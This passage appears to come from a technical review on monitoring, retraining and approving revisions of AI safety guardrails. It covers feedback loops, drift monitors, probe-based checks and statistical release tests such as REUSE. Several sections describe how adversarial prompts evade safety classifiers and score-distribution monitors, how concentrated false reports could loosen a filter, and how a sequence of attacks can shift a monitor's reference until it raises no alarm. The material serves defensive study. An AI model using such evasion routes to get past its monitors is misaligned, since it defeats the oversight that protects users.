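*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. In its example, a bank decides that a customer is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's terms, a model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that result from its use gives the same model. A stable model may not be the best one, because a different model might do better on the data that model's use would produce. A guardrail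 trained only on its own verdicts is an extreme case, because every version is stable, including bad ones.

Users' reactions can have the same effect as the bank's interest rate. If the 392 people with harmless blocked requests give up, while everyone with a harmful request tries again, 20 of the next 608 requests will be harmful. The guardrail's false alarms will have raised the harmful share from 2% to 3.3%, which makes its high scores slightly more accurate.

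Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses what it takes to escape such a loop. In the simplest model, the average label for a case is αf* + βf. Here f* is a signal that doesn't depend on the classifier, f is the current classifier's prediction, and α and β are their weights. Retraining then gives

f_new = αf* + βf.

If the labels are the classifier's own output, α is 0 and β is 1, so retraining changes nothing. If α is positive and β is between 0 and 1, each round multiplies the distance from the final value by β. Hardt proves that even when β is above 1, retraining can recover the independent signal, up to its scale, if the training method penalises large predictions strongly enough.

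Suppose the classifier can't tell the 400 blocked requests apart and scores them all at 90%. Reviewers label a random tenth of them, and the operators use the old scores as labels for the rest, so α is 0.1 and β is 0.9. The next version scores these requests at 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 90% = 81.2%, and the one after that at 73.3%. After six rounds the score is below 50%, so a guardrail with that threshold stops blocking them.

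If the operators use the verdicts, instead of the scores, as labels for the other nine tenths, the score is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 100% = 90.2% in every round, and the guardrail keeps blocking the requests. Hardt's convergence result doesn't apply because a verdict jumps at the threshold instead of changing in proportion to the score. The operators can fix this by discarding the verdicts and training only on the reviewed tenth, which brings the score down to about 2% in one round.

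In Hardt's model, three successive versions are enough to measure the strength of the feedback, β. In the example with reused scores, the score falls by 8.8 points and then by 7.9, and dividing the second fall by the first gives β = 0.9. The calculation fails if the environment also changes between rounds.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Operators could ignore the verdicts and learn from what happened after each request, but only when the request was answered. Nobody finds out what a user would have done with the answer to a blocked request. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions, where the judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they return for trial.

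*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves that learning from data collected under a bad rule can preserve that rule. If a bank's old rule rejects a group of applicants who would have repaid, the records contain no repayments from that group. A new rule that still rejects them can look optimal on the available data. The paper recommends partly random rules, so that no kind of case is excluded entirely.

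Approving a random sample of rejected cases suits loans better than dangerous requests, because operators don't know beforehand how many of the blocked requests are harmful. Letting through a random 5% of the 400 blocked requests would release 20. Since only 2% of the 400 are harmful, those 20 would include fewer than one harmful request on average. But if the guardrail had been right to block this kind of request, all 20 would have been harmful.

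Unlike a bank, a deployer can instead have people read the blocked requests. A random sample of 50 would contain about one harmful request, although all 50 were blocked as harmful. Harmful requests that were allowed are harder to find this way, because a random 50 of the 600 allowed requests has about a 35% chance of containing none of the 12 harmful ones.

Missing outcomes also make it harder to justify loosening a filter than tightening it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered this problem while helping a company automate small loans. Repayment records showed whether the new system was right to refuse loans that loan officers had approved, but there were no such records for loans the officers had refused and the system would approve.

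Similarly, if a new guardrail blocks 50 of the 600 requests that the old one allowed, the operators can check whether those 50 led to harm. If it instead allows 150 of the 400 that the old one blocked, the operators can't tell from outcomes alone how many of the 150 would have led to harm, because the old guardrail stopped them.

User complaints supply some of the missing information, but they may not be enough. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a system that assigns police patrols according to the crimes earlier patrols discovered. The system keeps sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rate. Reports from residents weaken this feedback loop, but in the model they can't remove it unless engineers also correct the data the system receives.

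### Wrong and hostile feedback

Labels from people can be wrong for a task because the annotators were asked a different question. *Judging facts, judging norms* identifies cases in which developers used factual labels to train systems that judge whether someone broke a rule. For example, if annotators marked every message that mentions a weapon, and developers treated those marks as violations, the resulting guardrail would block news reports and crime novels.

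Anyone whose reports influence the next version could also submit deliberately false ones to make the filter permit something harmful or block somebody else's legitimate work. Tests with random errors, such as VEPA's with 10% of the labels flipped, are a poor measure of this risk because an attacker can concentrate false reports on one subject. If 10,000 labels are spread evenly over 100 subjects, 100 false labels are only 1% of the total but could be every label on one subject.

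Human confirmation is one defence. At Sangfor, the security team must confirm a failure before a round of revision starts. This works only if the reviewers can recognise a false report, and it limits how quickly the system can learn.

*Provenance records* link each label or rule to its source, so that operators who discover a bad source can find everything that came from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers on agents that store and reuse their experience, recommends also tracking what a stored item may influence and where it applies. An item that is harmless when stored can become unsafe when the agent uses it more widely. For example, an exception meant for a hospital's pharmacists might become a rule for everyone. That an update is useful in one task is therefore not a reason to apply it elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found much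 more research on blocking or containing bad information than on repairing what a system has already derived from it.

*Limits on any one source* make it harder for one person to change the filter. In a scheme like LiSA, where five consistent reports can activate a policy, the system could count only one report per user for each policy. But one person may control several accounts, so the limit depends on how well the system checks who is behind each account.

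### Monitoring the scores

Human labels often arrive days or weeks after the decision, so some monitors look for drift without them. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one that compares a classifier's most recent scores with a fixed reference sample from the start of the stream. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|,

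where F(x) is the share of scores that are x or lower. If 95% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.5, D is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold set on streams without any change.

The experiment consisted of 800 runs, covering four safety classifiers, five kinds of changed input, windows of 100 and 200 scores, and 20 random seeds. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 changed ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) or known jailbreaks. A detection counted as validated if the alarm came after the change and a parallel stream without the change raised no alarm.

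This happened in 694 runs, or 86.8%. All 800 streams eventually set off an alarm, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, not missed changes. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Depending on the classifier and the kind of change, the average ranged from about 24 prompts to 94.

Leong cautions that the experiment tested whether the monitor could detect a constructed change in scores, not whether it could detect lost accuracy. The prompts went from harmless to mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have risen and triggered the alarm. A classifier can also lose accuracy without triggering an alarm. Leong collected 22 adversarial prompts that had fooled one of the classifiers, which scored most of them close to zero, like harmless text. The monitor on that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing two classifiers can help. In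 a larger test, a second classifier that the attack had not targeted disagreed with the first strongly enough to expose 37 of 49 such prompts.

The delays also apply to an abrupt change that affects all the traffic. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, that part had to reach 20% of the total for the monitor to detect it at least 80% of the time. More varied harmless traffic, which included programming, creative writing and longer conversations, raised the false alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

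After an alarm, Leong's system tries to restore a statistical guarantee by giving more weight to the old calibration examples that most resemble the new traffic. A small model estimates the weights by learning to tell old examples from new ones. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated the two groups perfectly and gave every old example the same minimum weight. The reweighting therefore had almost no effect, but the procedure reported no error.

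Llama Guard 3, one of the affected classifiers, produced prediction sets for known jailbreaks that contained the right label only 55.5% of the time, against a target of 90%. Compressing the classifier's internal representation from 4,096 numbers to 32 before estimating the weights raised this to 88.5%, but Leong measured that improvement on only one kind of change. Operators can at least detect the failure by checking whether the weights are all equal.

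Monitors can also fail unnoticed in simpler ways. When Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens, none returned a valid safety score in 100 attempts. Software that replaces an empty reply with a default score would hide the failure.

### Estimating whether verdicts match a written policy

Sandoval and Topcu's *regime-conditional verification* estimates the probability that each of a classifier's verdicts conflicts with the deployer's written policy. A language model first applies the policy to a sample of items. Linear probes then learn to predict, from the classifier's internal activations, when its verdict will differ from the language model's.

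"Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts have separate probes because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Suppose a shared probe gives the same score to a group of verdicts, of which 90% are "safe" and right 95% of the time, and 10% are "unsafe" and right 60% of the time. The best single estimate of the group's accuracy is 91.5%, which overstates the accuracy of the "unsafe" verdicts by 31.5 percentage points. Separate probes improved agreement with the policy in all 60 paired comparisons.

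The system reverses a verdict if the probe gives it less than a 50% chance of being right. Across three classifiers and two data sets, this raised agreement with the language model's judgements by 1 to 13 percentage points. It caught 29% to 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had let through. In three of the six combinations, it also increased the share of harmless items blocked by up to 7 percentage points.

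The same probes can detect drift, because their estimates of the error rate rise when the classifier receives items it handles badly. Sandoval and Topcu tested this with ten categories of harm excluded from the probes' training data. Each category grew from nothing to 30% of the traffic over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of the traffic. By then, about 7,300 items had arrived since the increase began, roughly 420 of them from the new category.

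The monitor also raised a false alarm in 14 of the 90 unchanged streams. A monitor of the score distribution, similar to Leong's, detected all 100 changes slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, but raised no false alarms. The probes are therefore not clearly better at detecting drift. Their advantage is that operators can refit them without retraining the classifier.

Refitting the probes succeeded within the labelling budget in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, usually with 600 labels or fewer. Success meant staying within 5 percentage points of the earlier miss and false alarm rates. The refitted probes caught more harmful items in the test sample than the old probes did in only 44 of those 79 episodes.

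Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences of successive attacks. After each successful repair, the latest attack became part of the reference traffic against which the monitor measured change. Two sequences ended with an attack that raised no alarm, because the reference already contained so many earlier attacks. Without an alarm, nobody labelled a sample, so nobody could tell whether that attack was doing damage. In the longest sequence, attacks eventually made up more than half of the reference traffic.

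The researchers simulated all the drift by inserting known categories into recorded single-turn English conversations. The probes also depend on how one language model applied the policy when the labels were collected. If the deployer later changes the policy, the probes will keep estimating agreement with the old version until someone supplies new labels.

### Practical drift and safety indicators

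Aviation safety engineers call a gradually shifting baseline *practical drift*. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes it as the growing gap between a system's actual safety in operation and the level of risk that somebody approved. People usually cause it through compromises that seem sensible, not by trying to evade the rules.

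One example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway. If the network's position estimate is too far off, the system must disengage the network. To clear the runway faster, operators might let the system tolerate a larger deviation before disengaging it. When nothing bad happens, this becomes normal practice, and somebody relaxes the next safeguard.

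Before the aircraft enters service, its developers write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Denney and Pai attach *safety indicators* to the claims in this argument. Each indicator combines a metric, a threshold and an amount of exposure, as in "at most one sideways departure from the runway in a million taxi operations". Such accidents are too rare to give much warning, so other indicators cover the individual safeguards. One allows at most two failures to disengage the network in ten taxi operations.

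In Denney and Pai's illustrative figures, the network disengaged correctly in 24 of 32 tests before deployment. After the operators relaxed the rule, it failed to disengage correctly in 4 of 10 operations, exceeding the limit of two. Combining the tests with the new data lowers the estimated reliability from 75% to 71%. The estimated probability of leaving the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, but the aircraft stays in the same official risk category because the categories are broad. If the operators also delay emergency braking, the estimated probability reaches 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original figure and above the approved limit, even if no aircraft has yet left a runway.

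The metric must keep its original definition, because if the operators counted only violations of the relaxed rule, some or all of the four failures would not be counted.

Such small samples are also noisy. A safeguard that still failed 25% of the time, as it did in testing, would fail more than twice in ten operations about 47% of the time. The factor of 1.49 also combines two effects. The safeguard's estimated failure rate rose by a seventh, while the estimated frequency of obscured runway markings rose by a third. Most of the increase therefore comes from a change in the environment, which Denney and Pai distinguish from practical drift. Engineers have to look at each indicator separately to tell the two apart.

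The same approach works for a guardrail. Suppose a deployer claims a miss rate of at most 5% in its safety case, and staff then raise the blocking threshold several times to reduce complaints. Counting misses against the originally approved policy will show the cumulative effect of those changes. If the company has changed its mind about what to forbid, the people responsible can revise the baseline openly, so that it doesn't just follow what staff have been doing.

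### Which monitors detect which causes

| Monitor | Changed inputs | Changed criteria | Self-selected data | Wrong or hostile feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | Yes, if the scores change | No | No, because retraining on verdicts can leave the scores unchanged | No |
| Probes for policy agreement | Yes, if the estimated error rate rises | Only after relabelling under the new policy | Yes, if the labels come from outside the classifier | Not if the probes learned from the same false labels |
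| Safety indicators | Yes, if they count the resulting failures | They reveal departures from the approved rule, but not that the rule is outdated | Only if the outcomes don't depend on the filter's verdicts | Only if the metric uses independent data |
| Human review of random allowed and blocked cases | Yes, but slowly if harm is rare | Yes, if reviewers apply the current criteria | Yes | Yes, if the reviewers are independent of the source |

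An alarm from any of these monitors can have several causes. Reviewers can check whether the criteria have changed by regrading a fixed set of old cases without looking at the earlier labels. Shankar and colleagues suggest that people may need to regrade whenever a model's outputs change. Suppose reviewers normally contradict 4% of the earlier labels, but this time contradict 12%. The cases are the same and the classifier played no part in the grading, so the difference must come from the reviewers or their criteria. Operators can also use the disagreements to identify which old labels to correct before they fit the next version.

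## How can a revision be tested before it replaces the version in use?

After correcting their labels and fitting a new version, operators still have to test whether it is better than the one in use. Its score on the data that prompted the revision is weak evidence, because they fitted the new version to those cases. They need to test it on cases they didn't use for fitting, and they need more of these cases to rule out rarer violations.

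### Testing for rare violations

Showing with 95% confidence that a filter's violation rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a violation (see the section on statistical guarantees). The probability that a filter with a rate of exactly 0.1% completes n independent trials without a violation is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. A single violation raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials.

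If n trials produce no violations, they support an upper limit of roughly 3/n on the violation rate. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 3,000 trials cover 30 kinds of threat equally, each kind has only 100 trials, which support a limit of about 3%. Sangfor's test set for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful cases, so catching all of them would show only that a guardrail's miss rate on that threat is below about 2.3%.

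The count also depends on whether reviewers recognise violations. When a trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers don't notice that a reply is harmful, they will record the trial as having no violations.

A good version can easily fail this test. If its true violation rate is 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, it still has a 45% chance of at least one violation in 3,000 trials.

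Strictly speaking, the trial count restarts with each version, so the 14 revisions that Sangfor's system completed between April and June 2026 would have required 42,000 trials.

For a guardrail, operators can save some of this work by running the old and new versions on the same messages. The new version can make a new mistake only where the two disagree. Suppose earlier tests showed that the old version lets through a harmful message in at most 0.1% of all cases, and the two versions agree on all 30,000 fresh messages, which nobody has to label. The disagreement rate is then below 0.01%, so the new version lets through a harmful message in less than 0.11% of cases. The 0.1% and 0.01% limits each have 95% confidence, so the 0.11% limit has at least 90%. The shortcut works less well for a robot, because one different action changes every state that follows.

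### Bio-creep

If operators required proof that every revision is better, they would reject some useful ones, such as a cheaper filter that performs about the same. Drug researchers use a *non-inferiority test* in similar cases. A new version passes if the data show that any loss in performance is smaller than a chosen margin.

Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of harmful cases, and each revision may lower this sensitivity by up to 2 percentage points. Ten revisions that each lose the full 2 points would reduce sensitivity to 75%, a gradual decline called *bio-creep*. The guardrail would then miss 25% of harmful cases instead of 5%, although nobody approved a loss of more than 2 points.

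A version that is 2 points worse than the one in use will rarely pass a well-designed test, because passing requires evidence that the loss is smaller than that. But with a large enough test set, most versions that are 1 point worse will pass, and twenty such revisions in a row add up to a loss of 20 points.

Noise in the data makes bio-creep more likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* explains that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because the two groups become more alike. Wrong test labels similarly hide differences between classifiers. If 10% are wrong at random, any difference in accuracy shrinks by a fifth, so a true loss of 2.4 points looks like 1.9 and falls within a 2-point margin.

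In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied bio-creep in software. A US proposal to let manufacturers update medical algorithms without a new review each time prompted the study. The researchers measured sensitivity and specificity (the share of harmless cases the software correctly leaves alone). A revision was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 points on either measure and improved on at least one.

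In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the losing measure alternating between proposals. In another, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives averages over 50 runs, and the number of approved versions includes the original.

| Policy | Declining proposals: versions approved | Final sensitivity | Alternating proposals: versions approved | Final sensitivity |
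|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 1.0 | 78.8% | 1.0 | 69.7% |
| Compare with the current version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 3.7 | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 2.2 | 77.9% | 43.4 | 74.9% |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 2.0 | 77.8% | 2.9 | 79.9% |
| Limit bad approvals relative to improvements | 1.9 | 77.7% | 2.9 | 79.9% |

In the simulation where proposals kept getting worse, comparing each revision with the current version let sensitivity fall by about 7 points, more than the margin for any one revision. Specificity fell by about as much. Comparing revisions with the original version prevented most of this loss, but in the other simulation it let through many revisions that were worse than the improved versions they replaced. For example, suppose the original guardrail catches 95% of harmful cases, a later version catches 98%, and the margin is 2 points. A candidate that catches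 94% is acceptable compared with the original, although adopting it would more than undo the improvement.

The last two policies in the table avoid both problems by comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. In the example, the candidate would have to catch at least 96%. Feng, Emerson and Simon call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, so a slow decline counts as an error even if every step is small.

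One policy limits the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 in a 15-round window. The policy tests a candidate against the oldest approved version first and stops as soon as the candidate fails. Each candidate's tests use up part of the error allowance, which the policy recovers once those tests are older than the window.

The other policy permits more bad approvals if the developer also delivers improvements. It divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new *benchmarks*, approved versions that proved better than the previous benchmark. If the policy counted every approval instead, a developer could raise the count by switching back and forth between two nearly identical versions.

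This protection slows down good revisions. When every proposal was 4 points better than the approved version on both measures, sensitivity over the run averaged about 75.5% with the two policies and 77.1% with comparison to the current version alone. The protection also covers only the length of the window. With an infinite window, the policy would never recover any of its allowance, so approvals would become increasingly hard to obtain. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that human experts do a full analysis every couple of years and leave the revisions in between to an automatic policy.

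### Sangfor's five-point allowance

Sangfor's release rule allows the F1 score on any earlier threat to fall by up to 5 points per version. Five versions followed the one trained on classical Chinese requests, so the rule would have allowed the score on that threat to fall from 96.7 to 71.7.

Ming and colleagues' published scores show no such decline. The classical Chinese score was still 96.2 at version 6, and the score for a threat the guardrail had already learned never fell by more than 0.9 points from one version to the next. The likely reason is the cumulative training data described earlier. Sangfor could make this stability a requirement by also comparing each version with the best score so far.

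Even a single 5-point drop can mean many more misses. Version 6 scored 99.2 on dangerous safety advice, which is consistent with one miss among the 128 harmful cases and one false alarm. A successor with 13 misses and one false alarm would score 94.3. The rule would still release it if it did well on the new threat and the other old ones, even though its miss rate on dangerous safety advice would have risen from under 1% to 10%.

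### Why useless revisions pass

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a test may approve a revision that is no improvement: operators choose the best of several candidates, they test many times, and they reuse a test set that has already influenced the candidates.

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate can make a revision look better than it is. Suppose ten candidates are exactly as good as the current version, and each measured difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the ten will appear about 1.5 points better on average. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured this problem on five collections of prediction tasks, some of them clinical. When any update that scored higher on validation data was accepted, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on data held out from the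 start. Among updates that had appeared to gain half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%.

Sunaryono's remedy divides the labelled data into three parts, chooses a candidate update using two of them and tests it on the third, repeating this until each part has been used once for testing. The method then resamples the combined results 20,000 times and accepts the update only if the gain exceeds a minimum in at least 95% of the samples. At most 1.7% of the updates accepted this way were false improvements. The method also rejects many small real gains. This is a drawback for a safety filter because a repair for a rare kind of harm may barely change the overall score.

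Testing many revisions raises the chance that a useless one will pass, even if every test uses new data. If 20 useless revisions each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Lowering each revision's chance to 0.25% keeps the overall chance below 5%, but operators rarely know how many revisions they will make. They can instead make each test stricter than the one before, so that the chances of passing a useless revision never add up to more than 5%.

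*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents that analyse data. One such agent decides whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. A false claim of equivalence corresponds to a harmful message that a guardrail lets through. Before releasing each version, the researchers simulate new studies of non-equivalent products and compute an upper confidence bound on the rate of false claims. They release the version only if this bound is below a limit in every simulated scenario.

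Apart from a small reserve, the error allowance for the r-th proposed update is

δ_r = 6δ/(π²r²).

These allowances add up to at most δ, however many updates follow. If δ is 0.5%, the first update gets about 0.3% and the tenth about 0.003%. By the theorem, the probability of ever releasing a version above the limit is at most δ, however the updates are chosen. The number of simulated studies required grows only logarithmically with r.

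In the experiments, a language model proposed one update in each of ten rounds. The target was a false-claim rate of at most 5%. Without this validation, the rate reached 9.8% for the drug agent and 18.3% for an agent that decides whether to launch a product feature. With it, neither rate exceeded 4.5%.

Sun, Zeng and Wang also show how to avoid some retesting. If every run of an agent follows one of a fixed list of paths, they test it under a stricter rule, which counts an error whenever any of the paths would lead to one. Operators can then replace the language model that picks the path without running new trials. The same idea would suit a guardrail whose language model chooses among fixed checks. But the guarantee covers only the scenarios the simulator generates. A developer without a good simulator has to collect and label harmful cases, which makes it tempting to reuse them.

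A guardrail that memorised its test set and blocked only the harmful messages in it would get a perfect score but miss every new harmful message. Reusing a test set can produce a weaker form of this problem even when nobody intends to cheat, because developers keep the changes that raise the score.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who learns only whether each revision passed. The original model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed revisions were worse. The developer changed the weight of an irrelevant variable and, if the revision passed, changed it further in the same direction. Each test used the same 100 cases and a 10% error level. In 75% of the runs, at least one inferior revision passed. By the end, the model appeared to rank cases better according to the tests, but on average it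 ranked them worse. This result reflects both repeated testing and reuse of the same cases, but it shows that limiting feedback to "pass" or "fail" isn't enough without a stricter error level.

### REUSE, an error budget for a reused test set

If developers see only the pass-or-fail decisions, we can count everything they could have learned from the test set. With one candidate per round, they submit one candidate in the second round if the first passed and another if it failed. Three rounds can therefore produce at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different candidates, and 15 rounds at most 32,767. For any given history of decisions, the candidate doesn't otherwise depend on the test set, so an ordinary statistical test is valid for it. Feng, Pennello and colleagues divide the error allowance among all these possible tests. When a candidate passes, they transfer its allowance to later tests.

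REUSE, which Sun and colleagues published in September 2026, extends this to several candidates per round and an unlimited number of rounds. In each round, a developer or an AI system proposes K candidates, and REUSE compares each with the current version on the same test set. It counts only the cases where exactly one of the two is right. If the two were equally good, each of these cases would be like a coin toss, so the probability of a candidate winning all m of them by luck would be 1/2ᵐ. If any candidate passes, REUSE promotes the one with the largest measured gain. The proposer learns which candidate was promoted, or that none was, but never sees a score or an individual test case.

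The error allowance for each comparison in round t, after p earlier promotions, is

δ(t, p) = α · w_t · v_p / [C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)],

where w_t = 1/[t(t + 1)] and v_p = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)]. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds in which promotions occurred. Each promotion could have gone to any of K candidates, which contributes Kᵖ, and the remaining factor of K covers the candidates in the present round.

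The table applies the formula with α = 5% and K = 8. It assumes that half of each allowance goes to the promotion test and half to estimating the size of the improvement. The last row also assumes 2,000 test cases, with the two versions differing in correctness on 10% of them.

| | Round 1, no promotions | Round 100, three promotions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible histories | 1 | About 80 million |
| Error allowance per comparison | 0.0016 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
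| Wins needed by a candidate that never loses | 11 | 53 |
| Smallest improvement it can reliably detect | 2.7 points | 6.0 points |

The allowance shrinks by a factor of about four trillion, but only about five times as many wins are needed, because each additional win halves the probability of a lucky streak. With a larger test set of 10,000 cases, the smallest detectable improvements fall to 1.2 and 2.7 points.

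To prove the guarantee, Sun and colleagues add up the allowances for every comparison that could occur. For a given round and number of promotions, multiplying δ(t, p) by the number of possible comparisons gives α · w_t · v_p. The weights w_t add up to 1 over all rounds, and the weights v_p add up to 1 over all numbers of promotions, so the total is at most α. So with probability at least 1 − α, every promoted version is truly better than the one it replaced, however long the process continues. This also rules out bio-creep in the average score, because a series of real improvements can't end below its starting point.

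The theorem requires that the test set play no part in creating the original system or the development data, and that it influence later candidates only through the promotion decisions. The second condition is hard to meet in a revision loop because engineers want to read the cases the new version got wrong. They would have to study failures in separate development data and keep the test set hidden from themselves.

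Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land, using a standard data set. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to the program. The table shows results from 30 runs with a test set of 2,000 cases. A promotion counted as false if the new version did no better than the old one on 50,000 separate cases.

| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in all runs | Final gain in accuracy |
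|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate with any measured gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Population-based search | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 points |
| Separate test of each candidate at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| 5% divided equally among all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

The share of false promotions fell from as much as 20.7%, with population-based search, to zero. REUSE still gained almost as much as the best method, probably because it uses much of its error allowance early, when large improvements are easiest to find. Dividing the allowance equally was much stricter in the first rounds. With 10,000 test cases, equal division gained 6.90 points and REUSE gained 7.19, again without false promotions.

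The case for REUSE rests mainly on the theorem. Equal division doesn't correct for reuse but also had no false promotions in either test, so the experiment doesn't show that REUSE's correction for past decisions was necessary. Thirty runs are also too few to confirm a 5% limit, since the upper confidence limit on the error rate after 30 runs without an error is about 10%.

Nobody has yet shown how well REUSE works for safety constraints, and Sun and colleagues leave safety measures to future work. A revision can raise the average score while making a system much less safe. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful, and a revision lowers a guardrail's false alarm rate by 2 points but raises its miss rate from 5% to 50%. The guardrail's overall accuracy still improves by about 1.5 points. A test for a safety filter would therefore need a separate limit on the miss rate, preferably for each serious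 kind of harm, and enough harmful cases to check it.

### Approval when the population changes

All these tests depend on future cases resembling the test cases. Feng, Emerson and Simon tested their policy for limiting bad approvals in a simulation where they did not. The proposed versions were worse than the approved one on average but better at certain times. The policy approved some of them at those times, and average sensitivity over the run was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for keeping the original. When performance varied over time but the ranking of the versions stayed the same, the policy made almost no bad approvals.

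In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) proposes a method that learns from experience how readily to approve updates. It runs many approval strategies in parallel, from very cautious to very eager. After each batch of labelled data, it shifts weight towards the strategies that would have led to smaller losses. For example, if two strategies start with equal weight and one has a loss 0.2 higher, a learning rate of 2 leaves it with 67% of the other's weight.

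The deployed system can also abstain from a decision, for example by asking a human, and each abstention counts as a fixed loss. Suppose a wrong decision has an average loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.1. The method chooses only among versions whose estimated loss, including an allowance for uncertainty, is not much above 0.1. Feng proves that the average loss over time stays below the loss from abstaining plus a chosen margin. In simulations, the method abstained more when performance often dropped and approved updates quickly when conditions were stable.

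The proof assumes that the population changes gradually, so that no candidate's average loss can jump by more than a known amount. A new jailbreak that spreads overnight can break this assumption. The method also needs correct labels for every case in each batch. Like the long-run guarantees described earlier, its bound on average loss permits a short period of serious failures. For a safety filter, "abstain" would have to mean holding a message for review. If it meant letting the message through, the loss from abstaining would no longer be fixed.

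### Which evidence survives an edit

Some earlier evidence can remain useful after a constraint is edited. In *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* (October 2026), Li and Chen propose a way to track which evidence is still valid. They store each statistical result with the experiment that produced it, the exact quantity it measured, the assumptions behind it and the share of the error allowance it used. A result can support a new claim only if a stated relation connects it to that claim.

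The example uses simulated records of how long 100 aircraft engines will last. The old convention caps each engine's remaining life at 200 cycles and divides by 200. The new one caps it at 125 and divides by 125. An old value x therefore converts exactly to the smaller of 1 and 8x/5. The goal is to find out whether the average under the new convention is at most 0.5.

| Event | Evidence about the new average | Possible range | Answer |
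|---|---|---|---|
| The convention changes | Old average and 32 converted values | 0.187 to 0.867 | Undecided |
| Staff measure 68 engines directly | 32 converted and 68 direct values | 0.596 | No |
| Someone withdraws the conversion rule | 68 direct values | 0.409 to 0.729 | Undecided |
| Staff measure the other 32 directly | 100 direct values | 0.596 | No |

After the withdrawal, staff have to measure only the 32 engines whose values came from the conversion. If the records had contained only the final average of 0.596, staff could not have known which values to replace. If a script had converted some of a guardrail's test labels after a policy change, provenance records, described in the section on drift, would similarly identify which labels to replace.

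Discarding a result doesn't restore the error allowance it used. If operators have a total allowance of 5% and one test uses 2%, only 3% remains for all later tests, even if they discard the result. Otherwise, they could repeat a test until it passed and discard the failures.

Li and Chen also found a mistake in a published theorem about carrying evidence over to a newly chosen hypothesis. In their counterexample, 256 hypotheses each start with one unit of evidence. One of them, picked at random, ends up with nearly 256 units and the rest with almost none, so the expected amount for each is still one. An analyst who then chooses the hypothesis with the most evidence and keeps its whole total has 255.7 units every time, although under the theorem the total should exceed 120 at most 5% of the time. The corrected theorem measures later evidence relative to what the hypothesis already had when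 the analyst chose it, which removes the advantage of choosing after seeing the evidence.

The system can check whether a conclusion follows from the recorded evidence, but not whether the evidence is genuine. When Li and Chen replaced a true measurement range with a consistent forgery, the check accepted the wrong conclusion.

Keeping old evidence doesn't always save work. In a test on census data, the system kept only summaries of earlier results, and its method for choosing new cases to inspect needed a median of 10,112 inspections over a series of changes. Starting afresh after each change needed 3,584 inspections and settled slightly more of the questions.

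## How are versions released and withdrawn, and who approves them?

After a revision passes its tests, operators have to release it without disrupting the system and be able to withdraw it if it does harm. They may also have to establish months later which version led to a disputed decision and who approved that version.

### What a version has to record

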